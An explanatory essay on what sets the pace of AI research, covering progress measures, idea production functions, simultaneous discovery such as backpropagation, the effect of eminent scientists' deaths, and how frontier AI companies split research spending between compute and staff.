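# How Funding, Institutions and Security Shape the Pace of AI Research

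## What sets the pace of research: measures, models and the two positions

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is designing, training and testing computer systems to do tasks that would otherwise take human thought. Most of the field now works with neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. This learning phase, called training, takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Universities, government laboratories and companies all do AI research, but a few frontier companies, which train models at or near the highest current capability, build the strongest systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

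AI research has moved fast since the early 2010s, and people who follow it disagree about whether to credit a few good ideas or the money, machines and stable jobs that let researchers look for ideas at all. The answer matters to anyone who wants to speed research up, slow it down or forecast it, because a bigger budget will hardly change the pace if progress depends on rare insights. Answering the question requires a measure of pace, and AI has several that give conflicting results.

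### Measures of pace

The oldest way to measure a science's progress is to count its papers and patents. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that AI papers and patents both double about every ten years, while computing resources double roughly every two. These counts give a trivial paper the same weight as one that changes the field, and they miss work that companies keep private.

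Benchmarks, fixed tests with a numerical score, come closer to what people mean by progress. But most have a ceiling: modern models score perfectly on MNIST, an old test of reading handwritten digits. To get around this, Douglas and Verstyuk combined 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets into one index, which rises when someone beats a record or introduces a new test. It has doubled every two and a half to three years, several times faster than the number of papers. Part of that rise presumably reflects researchers' eagerness to write new tests, so the index is not a clean measure of ability either.

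Two newer measures are designed to place models from different years on one scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. The time horizon, from the testing organisation METR, is the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a study of whether AI could accelerate its own development, treat these as the common yardsticks and warn that both have flaws. An index point has no natural size. Sixteen points separate Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from its Claude Opus 4.8, and one point separates Opus 4.8 from Opus 4.7, but nobody knows whether the last point represents as much progress as the first. The time horizon stops working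 once even the longest tasks in the test suite are too easy for the models. Both measures also favour work that is easy to score, so they may rise quickly while AI's usefulness elsewhere lags.

A third approach measures algorithmic progress, or improvement in methods, by how much less compute is needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to train a model to match the basic text-prediction score of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 a year. Other estimates they collect range from a factor of three a year for the first phase of training to ten for the whole process.

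Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely because nobody observes it directly. Analysts take the gain in capability, subtract what extra compute alone would have delivered, and credit the remainder to better methods. Economists use the same approach to estimate total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. In both cases the remainder includes everything the analyst failed to measure, which for AI can include better training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Estimates of the compute behind models released since 2024 are also uncertain, which makes the recent remainders less reliable than earlier ones.

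Effective compute is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, as it has since 2010, and efficiency improves threefold, effective compute grows twelve- to fifteenfold. This calculation assumes that a better method helps equally at every scale, but the evidence is against that. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose work Cunningham and colleagues discuss, estimate that efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest.

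An extreme formula in Cunningham and colleagues' appendix shows how the gains from better methods can depend on compute. Let capability equal the smaller of A (methods) and T (training compute), times T. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising A again to 200 adds nothing unless T also increases. They also offer a less extreme reading of the Gundlach result, in which researchers may have found methods suited to large machines because they had large machines. Researchers have little reason to look for methods they cannot run, and no way to test them. If so, budgets partly determine which ideas researchers find, and the effects of ideas and money are hard to separate even in principle.

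### The two positions

One view is that scarce insight sets the pace of research, and that money spent between insights buys refinements. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds a version of this view when he says AI is returning to an "age of research" after years of building ever larger models. Large differences in ability between researchers support the view. *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of Steve Wozniak, who could design computers with half as many chips as those on sale and later co-founded Apple. Hewlett-Packard paid him $25,000 in 1976, about 1.2 times the average for a male graduate. If talent varies that much more than pay, spending on salaries will not show how much talent a field has.

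The other view is that insight comes when funding and tools are in place and researchers are secure. The best-known version in AI concerns tools. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which exploit growing compute have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of a problem. Douglas and Verstyuk note that much discussion treats compute as the dominant factor. Others who hold this view care more about how institutions treat researchers than about the amount of funding. Guzey and colleagues partly share this view. They suggest that if important research has become harder, the cause may be the way science is organised, and they prefer reform to more money for existing structures.

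Few people hold either view in its pure form. Several researchers have often made the same discovery at about the same time, which is evidence against the view that progress depends on one exceptional mind. The opposing view, that progress depends on resources, has trouble explaining why a large budget can produce only small gains for years. The chess program Stockfish has improved both gradually and suddenly. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tracked how much less computing the program needed for the same strength between 2013 and 2024. Volunteers' frequent updates led to steady gains, the kind of progress that seems to come from effort. The program then improved suddenly in 2020, when the developers added neural networks, an idea from a field outside computer chess with far more people and machines.

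Douglas and Verstyuk quantify a mixed position. They model AI output as compute raised to the power 0.20 times researchers raised to the power 0.80, taking the 0.20 from the share of research organisations' income that does not go to wages. Five doublings of compute, which take ten years, therefore double output once. This matches the growth in papers and patents. The split is probably out of date for frontier companies. It assumes that AI has always taken the same fraction of the world's computing, although they note that the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 1 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18 per cent in 2022.

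### The idea production function

Economists have a standard equation for this kind of question, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995. It gives the rate of discovery from research effort and what people already know:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, which for AI usually means the efficiency of methods, and dA/dt is the speed at which it grows. L is research effort, in the simplest case the number of researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent. If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the discoveries. If it is lower, researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work, which economists call stepping on toes. The exponent β (beta) sets how past discoveries affect later ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ · A^(−β), so whenever β is above zero, a team of fixed size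 makes smaller percentage gains each year as knowledge accumulates.

The two positions correspond roughly to different values of these exponents. Someone who believes that only insight counts expects λ to be close to zero, because in their view hiring more researchers does not help. At the opposite extreme, Paul Romer's 1990 growth model has λ equal to 1 and β equal to 0, so a permanent increase in the number of researchers permanently raises the growth rate. Nearly all the evidence points to β above zero.

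For example, suppose λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, in units where the original team and the original methods both count as 1. Methods initially improve by 100 per cent a year. Doubling the team at this point multiplies the rate of discovery by 2^0.75, or about 1.68, so the second half of the team adds about two-thirds as much as the first. The table shows the original team as its methods improve, and the team size needed to keep growth at 100 per cent.

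| Efficiency of methods (A) | Growth rate, original team | Absolute gain per year, original team | Team needed for 100 per cent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 50% | 2 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 25% | 4 | 6.3 |
| 64 | 12.5% | 8 | 16 |

After a 64-fold improvement, the project needs sixteen times the staff to keep improving at its old percentage rate. Growth can stay steady if the staff keeps growing. In the long run, A grows at λ/β times the growth rate of L. Here λ/β is 1.5, so a team that expands by 10 per cent a year improves its methods by about 15 per cent a year. The third column shows that the original team keeps becoming more productive in absolute terms, so whether its ideas are getting harder to find depends on whether one measures absolute or percentage gains.

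### The rising cost of a doubling

Bloom, Jones and colleagues made the best-known measurement of these diminishing returns in *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (2020). Their main example is Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. They report that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

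The method, which Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) had set out in a working paper of the same title, defines research productivity as growth divided by the number of researchers. For chips they took growth as a constant 35 per cent a year, the rate that doubling every two years implies. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree. The number of graduates that the money could have hired rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since growth was constant, productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year.

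The estimated rise in semiconductor research depends on which spending is counted. It was 8-fold when the study counted only the part of each firm's research that its patents tied to semiconductors. With Intel and its rival AMD alone it was 352-fold, but Intel accounted for just 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's growth. The study found falling research productivity in nearly every other case it covered, including corn, soybeans, cancer and heart disease, though one of its two measures for cotton rose. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

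Chips have the mildest diminishing returns of all the cases where β could be estimated, with a β of 0.2 against 3.4 for the whole economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because firms added researchers so fast that they used up the easier improvements sooner.

Several critics object that percentage growth is an arbitrary baseline. The economist Brad DeLong, an early critic, was responding in *Must-Read* (DeLong 2017) to a draft that put the increase in people needed to double chip density at 25-fold. Chips were by then some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and he did not find it surprising that the next doubling, to 64 million, should take 25 times as many people as the first. Later that year, in *Should-Read* (DeLong 2017), he asked again why percentage growth should be the benchmark.

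Guzey and colleagues calculated how much the measured change in research productivity depends on how an idea is defined. On the same transistor curve, productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the transistor count by a fixed percentage, but rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Guzey and colleagues also found that Bloom and colleagues were inconsistent. They measured medical ideas in years of life saved because life expectancy rises in a roughly straight line, but used percentages for crop yields, which rise the same way. Guzey and colleagues argue that when the definition of an idea follows the historical trend, output per year is roughly constant by construction, so the result depends only on the number of researchers.

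In their reply, dated September 2021 and printed with the essay, Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentages because percentage growth underlies the long rise in living standards. They add that if some of the series grow only linearly while research effort grows exponentially, exponential growth is even harder to achieve. They ask whether anyone believes that the same number of equally good researchers was pushing Moore's Law forward in 1975 and in 2005. The critics do not believe this either. The critics make four successive adjustments that turn the 18-fold rise into a halving, but they present this as a test of robustness, and the later adjustments are suppositions.

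The study supports a narrower claim than its title suggests. Bloom and colleagues concede in the working paper that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, and the study's answer to that question seems right. This is often the relevant question for AI, because forecasters extrapolate in multiples and want to know how much research effort another threefold gain will take. The study is much weaker evidence that ideas are scarce. Critics raise the possibility that chip firms grew old and bureaucratic, which made it twice as hard for researchers to get an idea into production. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may have turned to defensive research that protects their market position. Either change would lower measured research productivity even if the supply of ideas stayed the same.

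The trend may not carry over directly to AI. For two categories of cancer research, productivity rose considerably between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, and Bloom and colleagues suggest that ideas may get easier to find at first in some areas. Large-scale AI is a young enough field that its research productivity could still be rising or could already be falling.

### Cause and effect

Even perfect measurements showing that money and discovery rise together would not show which caused the other, because success also attracts money. Bloom and colleagues suspect this happened with chips, where demand for better ones grew so fast that firms found it worth paying for more and more research even as its productivity fell. The feedback is tighter in AI, where better models bring in revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute helps produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues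 add that expectations finance most of the spending, so the money can arrive before the success investors expect.

More statistical analysis of the same data does not help much. Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research input should at least explain progress better than the assumption that input has no effect (λ = 0). They report that often no measure passes this test. A badly chosen input can also fail, so this result does not show that progress depends only on insight. It is often unclear what to count. For chess programs, the input could be the few people who work on the best engines or everyone in the world who writes game-playing software, and in a new field the first number grows far faster than the second. An analyst who counts people but leaves out the compute they use for trials will attribute to the people progress that came from the compute.

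Researchers can estimate the effect of funding from natural experiments, which are outside events that change conditions for some researchers and not others, for reasons unrelated to how promising their work was. Suppose there are two groups of similar laboratories, each group publishes ten papers a year, and a new law doubles the first group's budget. Some years later the first group publishes sixteen papers a year and the second publishes thirteen. A before-and-after comparison of the first group would attribute all six extra papers to the money. But the second group gained three papers without it, so the estimated effect of the money is three papers a year. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would otherwise have grown by the same amount. Ideas also spread between laboratories, and the estimate is too low if the second group learned from the first.

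Such events, whether natural or political, have been far more common in biology, chemistry, physics and mathematics than in AI, and none has changed a frontier company's budget. A company could run the experiment itself. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and experimental compute (the computing power used for trials and unreleased models) and compare what the teams achieve. They admit that this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour and keep staffing the same. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, though this would collect their opinions about the effect without measuring it.

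## Simultaneous discovery and the importance of particular researchers

A natural experiment in funding changes the money but keeps the same researchers. Testing how much a particular researcher matters would mean removing that person while conditions stay the same. This is hard to do directly, so sociologists first relied on simultaneous discovery. If several people with no contact make the same discovery at about the same time, none of them was necessary to it, and more of the credit belongs to what they shared, such as earlier results, instruments and a problem that someone wanted solved. The standard example is calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz developed separately in the seventeenth century. Sociologists call such cases multiples, and discoveries made by only one person singletons.

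### The argument from multiples

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas listed some 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Ogburn's *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (1923) gave a reason to expect this pattern. Inventions add to a stock, and the size of the stock strongly affects how often new ones appear, so culture grows somewhat like money at compound interest. This is the case where β is zero in the idea production function. Ogburn did not expect growth to be smooth, and he counted vested interests among the obstacles to it.

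The sociologist Robert K. Merton made the strongest version of the claim in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), which held that singletons, rather than multiples, need a special explanation. His hypothesis, as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, was that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". His best evidence concerned Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. They remained unknown after his death, and other people made them again. This is close to an experiment, because Cavendish's results cannot have influenced the people who repeated them. Merton (1963) added that scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had all repeatedly pointed out multiples, so the theory of multiples is itself a multiple.

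The evidence has several weaknesses. Anyone who compiles a list of simultaneous discoveries must decide when two discoveries are the same, and looser descriptions produce more matches. The telegraph has many inventors if it means any device that sends messages along an electric wire, but far fewer if it means a particular circuit with a particular code. Fame also distorts the list, because historians look for forerunners of celebrated discoveries and seldom of minor ones. Other multiples may go uncounted, since a researcher who sees a rival's result in print may drop the work and leave no trace. *Multiple Discovery* (2026), a survey of cases, includes some that do not easily fit the pattern. Merton's hypothesis that all discoveries are "in principle" multiples could accommodate even those, because any singleton can be treated as a multiple that publication cut short.

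A list of 150 cases also doesn't give the share of all discoveries that are multiples, which is the figure that matters. A simple calculation shows why. In each of two hypothetical fields, ten researchers work independently on the same problem for a fixed period. In one field, every researcher has a 10 per cent chance of solving it. In the other, one outstanding researcher has a 50 per cent chance and the other nine have 2 per cent each.

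| Field | Chance that someone solves the problem | Same chance without the ablest researcher | Share of solved problems with two or more solvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal researchers | 65% | 61% | 41% |
| One outstanding researcher and nine others | 58% | 17% | 15% |

Two fields can solve problems at similar rates even if one of them depends almost entirely on a single person. A historian could tell them apart by the share of their discoveries that are multiples, meaning discoveries made independently by more than one researcher. A count of multiples alone would not be enough, because both fields produce some.

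The same calculation implies that spending more on researchers brings diminishing returns. If the first field doubles to twenty equal researchers, the chance of a solution rises from 65 to 88 per cent, a gain of about a third for twice the staff. Most of the extra effort duplicates other researchers' work. Frequent multiples therefore suggest that individual researchers are replaceable and that λ, the return to adding researchers, is well below 1.

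### Who invented backpropagation

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, is a well-documented case in AI of something that more than one person discovered independently. A neural network passes an input through layers of simple units, and numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error in the output, which requires knowing how much the error would change if each weight changed slightly. Measuring this by altering one weight at a time and rerunning the whole network would take a million extra runs for a network with a million weights.

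Backpropagation calculates how much each weight affects the error, using one run forwards and one pass backwards. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input, 2, by a weight of 3 to get 6, then multiply the 6 by a weight of 0.5 to get an output of 3. If the correct answer is 1, the error is the square of the difference, which is 4. The backward pass starts at the output, where a small rise raises the error by four times as much, twice the difference of 2. The last weight multiplies 6, so its effect on the error is 4 × 6 = 24. The effect of the intermediate number, 6, is 4 × 0.5 = 2. The first weight multiplies the input of 2, so its effect is 2 × 2 = 4. Each step after the first reuses an earlier result.

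The mathematician Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains that the amount of computation this procedure needs, relative to a single run, does not depend on the number of weights. Computing the full set of effects, called the gradient, takes about three times as many multiplications as a single run. Mathematicians call the general procedure the reverse mode of differentiation, and Griewank found inventors of it in many fields. Gerardi Ostrowski used it in models of chemical processes in about 1965. Bernt Speelpenning arrived at it around 1980 while working on how to generate efficient computer code. Griewank himself rediscovered it in 1987, when a colleague challenged him to name a function whose gradient could not be computed with about as few operations as the function itself.

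The Finnish computer scientist Seppo Linnainmaa described the complete method in his 1970 master's thesis. He wanted to estimate how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, which also requires knowing how much each intermediate number affects the result. He told Griewank that the idea came to him in a park in Copenhagen, where Helsinki researchers took computing jobs too large for their own machine. He wrote the thesis in Finnish and published some of the results in English only in 1976. He did not present the method as an efficient way to compute gradients, and it drew little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

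The American researcher Paul Werbos arrived at backpropagation while thinking about learning systems. According to *backstory of backpropagation*, an online essay on the method's history, he developed it in 1971 but could not get it published until about 1982. His 1974 doctoral thesis contained it, but few people read theses. Funding for neural network research was also scarce in those years.

The psychologist David Rumelhart reinvented backpropagation in 1982 and published it with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986. He admitted that he had not cited the earlier work because it was so obscure. Their mathematics was not new, but their paper appeared in *Nature*, one of the most widely read scientific journals, and showed that the inner layers of a network could learn useful features that nobody had designed. By then researchers could also try the method on their own computers, which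 probably helped. According to the essay, the 1986 paper became so popular that nobody needed to reinvent backpropagation again. That is true of neural networks, but Griewank rediscovered the method in another field a year later.

The number of people who discovered backpropagation depends on how it is described. At least half a dozen people invented the mathematical procedure, but fewer, including Werbos and Rumelhart, invented it as a way to train neural networks. Frank Rosenblatt, who built early neural networks called perceptrons, wrote of a "back-propagating error-correction procedure" in 1962, but he does not count as an inventor of backpropagation because his procedure used improvised rules to assign errors to the inner layer and did not compute gradients.

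Backpropagation has a long list of inventors partly because researchers in different fields rarely read one another's work. If Linnainmaa had published in English in 1970 and mentioned gradients, several of the others might have learned of the method instead of reinventing it. Many independent discoveries of the same idea can therefore be a sign of ripe conditions, poor communication, or both.

### The idea and its date

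The repeated inventions of backpropagation are good evidence that somebody would have found it, but much weaker evidence that it had to reach neural network research in the 1980s. Control theory, the mathematics of steering rockets and other moving systems, already contained nearly all of it. The adjoint method was widely known among control theorists in the 1950s, and the essay on the method's history describes backpropagation as a slight generalisation of it.

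Rosenblatt and his contemporaries still missed backpropagation. Their units usually output either 0 or 1, as biologists then believed real neurons did. A tiny change to a weight in such a network usually changes nothing, so there is no gradient to pass backwards. Rosenblatt mostly set the first layer's weights at random and trained only the second, even though he had studied units with continuous outputs, which would have removed the obstacle. The essayist suggests several other reasons, including distrust of gradient methods and a wish to keep a distance from the field that included control theory, but puts bad luck first. If these guesses are roughly right, the date of the discovery depended on chance and on which groups of researchers talked to each other.

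Someone may be almost certain to discover an idea eventually, but the date is not fixed. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone finds it, the chance of discovery within sixty years is 95 per cent, and the average wait is twenty years. Doubling the number of researchers would cut the average wait to about ten years. The pace of research depends on the length of that wait, even when the discovery itself is inevitable.

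It is harder to say how much the delay set AI back. Backpropagation is most useful in large networks with plenty of data, and nobody in 1960 had a computer that could train one. An earlier discovery might have gone unused for years until computers were powerful enough. It might also have kept more people interested in neural networks during the decades when most of the field had abandoned them.

### When a leading scientist dies

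Early deaths come closer than historical lists of simultaneous discoveries to showing what happens when a field loses one researcher, and economists can treat a sudden death as a natural experiment. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied what happened to the colleagues of 112 eminent American life scientists who died unexpectedly.

An earlier working paper, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), describes the full design. The economists started with 10,349 elite scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, and selected the 112 who died unexpectedly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. These scientists had 5,267 coauthors on medical school faculties. The economists matched nearly all of these coauthors with someone of similar career age and past output who had worked with an elite scientist who did not die. They counted each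 coauthor's papers, giving more weight to those in frequently cited journals, and compared the two groups before and after the death.

The coauthors' output fell by about 8 per cent relative to their counterparts. Some of that was work they would have done with the star, but their output of other papers also fell by about 5 per cent. The decline became statistically clear only after three or four years and did not reverse, which makes grief an unlikely explanation.

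The economists tested several other explanations. If the coauthors had lost skills they could not replace, the star's closest and most recent partners should have lost the most, but their extra losses were small and statistically insignificant. If stars mainly gave access to money, losses should have been larger when the star had sat on a panel awarding grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, but they were not. The quarter of coauthors whose topics were closest to the star's lost 11 or 12 per cent on top of the roughly 6 per cent that the others lost. Working at the same institution made no measurable difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the coauthors lost a source of ideas, though they call the case circumstantial and cannot rule out that stars had influence with journal editors.

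This supports the view that particular people matter, but only for those around them, since a field could still make up the loss if other people took over the work. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) extended the study to whole fields. Its title comes from the physicist Max Planck's remark that new truths win because their opponents eventually die.

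"Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?" examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, 41 per cent of them suddenly. For every paper on which one of these stars was the senior author in the last five years of life, an algorithm collected the papers closest to it in content, and each collection counted as a subfield. The yeast biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had twelve such papers and therefore twelve subfields. One was built around a 1998 paper in *Science*, which the study matched with papers that living stars published in the same journal that year. In all, the study compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 that had not.

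After a star's death, papers by former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about 11 per cent of the papers in these subfields, so the fall in their output reduced the total by about 2 per cent, while the rise in everyone else's increased it by about 8 per cent. This is consistent with the study's overall estimate of a 5.2 per cent rise, which is too imprecise to distinguish confidently from no change.

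The extra papers were unusually highly cited. The number of papers by non-collaborators that later ranked in the top 1 per cent for citations rose by about 38 per cent, while the number in the bottom quarter did not rise. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They addressed its central questions but drew on literature from outside it, and they seldom overturned existing work.

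It is less clear why outsiders had stayed away. Only three of the 452 stars had sat on an NIH grant panel in the five years before their deaths, and another three had edited journals, so very few could have blocked newcomers directly. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The rise after a star's death was about 13 per cent for the more cited half of stars and about 4 per cent, not statistically different from zero, for the rest. Newcomers were also fewer in fields where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels or held most of the funding. The economists present these comparisons as correlations, and some of the differences are not statistically significant. In the abstract of an earlier draft, they wrote more bluntly that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

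These results weaken the case that some researchers are irreplaceable, but they do not settle it. The count of papers excludes the star's own work, so it also misses whatever the star would have gone on to discover. The average also covers thousands of small subfields, so a few exceptional researchers could matter enormously without changing it much.

The findings may not apply to frontier AI either. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending them to fields such as particle physics, where expensive equipment concentrates the work in a few large teams. An outsider can enter a biology subfield with a modest laboratory and a grant, but training a frontier model takes a company's computing budget, which no researcher's death or departure makes available. When a leading AI researcher leaves, the replacement is more likely to come from inside the same company or from a rival with its own computing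 resources.

### Ideas that conditions might not have produced

To show that an idea depended on one person, a historian would need a case in which many capable people had the knowledge, tools and motive to find it for years but did not. One person would then have to find it, with nobody else doing so independently for a long time afterwards. This last condition is hard to test because once an idea is published, nobody else can discover it independently, and no one can tell whether a rival was a month or a century behind.

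Hidden discoveries are better evidence, which is why Cavendish's papers were so useful to Merton. Linnainmaa's thesis, in a language few of his peers could read, was nearly as well hidden, and other people found the same method within a few years. But hidden discoveries are also a biased sample, because historians recognise a forgotten idea as important mostly when someone has later found it again. An idea that nobody found again might lie unnoticed in an archive.

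Rosenblatt's 1962 book may be another case of multiple discovery in AI. It contains a diagram of residual connections, which let a signal skip over a layer of the network and became standard in AI only after 2015. The gap of more than fifty years is weak evidence about the role of genius, because such connections help mainly in networks with many layers, which nobody could train in 1962. The essay on backpropagation also credits Rosenblatt with inventing recurrent networks, vision models and even neural Turing machines, partly based on chapter headings. Such loose matching makes lists of multiples unreliable.

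The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is the most obvious modern candidate for an advance that depended on particular researchers. A team at Google published it in 2017. It brought large gains in efficiency, and rivals quickly adopted it. Its central mechanism, attention, lets a model weigh the relevance of each part of its input. Translation researchers had already used attention for about three years, which suggests that another group would have developed something similar before long, though nobody can test this.

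None of these is clearly an idea that only one person could have had. Methods that frontier companies keep secret could be a better test, because others can keep looking for a method that has not been published. Two companies that arrived at the same unpublished method would count as independent discoverers only if no employee had carried it from one to the other and neither had learnt from the other's products that such a method was possible.

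## What AI companies' research money buys: computing power and researchers

Frontier companies that keep their methods secret have mostly kept their research budgets secret too, so outsiders have relied on leaks. That began to change in 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published accounts as they sold shares in Hong Kong in January, and Anthropic filed a prospectus in October. The accounts show roughly how much a company spends on people and on machines, a first step towards working out what people and machines each contribute.

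### Inside a research budget

Epoch AI has split the spending of three companies into compute for research, compute for running finished models for customers, staff, and everything else.

| Share of spending | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
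| Other | counted with staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

Research compute is the largest expense for all three companies. Anthropic's figures are the least reliable, because Epoch AI took them from press reports of the company's projections near the end of the year.

AI companies use most of their research compute to test ideas at several scales, generate training data and train models they never release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of released models. The total comes from documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a forecast for the last quarter.

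Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of each model's final training run. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. A run near the middle of those ranges, with 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, would cost about $350 million.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the share spent on final runs at two Chinese companies, over a year of spending each. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million, against 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models' final runs, the share falls to about 12 per cent, but this is an underestimate because the total still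 includes research spending on Hailuo. Final runs probably take a larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

The newest figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers and at most $640 million on free access. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier. The $5.93 billion figure is the outlet's estimate, because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool and does not publish this split. Revenue reached $16.3 billion in the same six months, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports, and the company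 made its first quarterly operating profit. Sales to customers can now pay for a good part of the research.

"Internal use" includes a new kind of research labour: AI agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with little supervision, now write code and run experiments for the companies that built them. The companies do not publish what this costs, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues quote this figure but note that nobody outside the company knows the share itself. It could still be small if it started from a tiny base. Anthropic plans to make AI that improves AI the core of its business, according to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

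### Substitutes or complements

A research manager with an extra $10 million can hire people or rent chips. How much the choice matters depends on how easily one can stand in for the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with an equation that economists call a constant-elasticity production function:

F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

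F is research effort, which replaces the number of researchers in the idea production function. K is research compute, L is the amount of human (or AI) thinking, and γ sets the weight of compute. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits research effort. The table shows how research effort changes when a company multiplies its researchers without buying more chips, if both inputs start at 1 and have equal weight.

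| σ | Effort with 10 times the researchers | Effort with 100 times the researchers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Good researchers can save computing power by choosing better experiments or learning more from small ones. But ideas may need testing at close to full scale, in which case extra researchers would have to wait for chips.

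Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how companies responded to prices. If salaries rose by 10 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that could easily replace researchers with compute would raise its compute per employee by much more than 10 per cent, while one that needed both would hardly change the ratio. Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, chip prices, headcounts and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering 27 company-years. They estimated σ at 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

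Frontier models keep growing, so an experiment large enough to be informative in 2020 may reveal little about a 2024 model. In the second version, they therefore measured compute as the number of near-frontier-scale experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute. The new estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At σ = 0, extra researchers contribute nothing without extra experiments.

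The two versions differ because calculation got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. If the price of calculation halves while the frontier model becomes eight times as large, an experiment at the same relative scale costs four times as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute throughout. In the first version, they did so because compute was getting cheaper relative to staff and could substitute for them. In the second, compute was getting more expensive, and companies spent more on it because they could not do without it.

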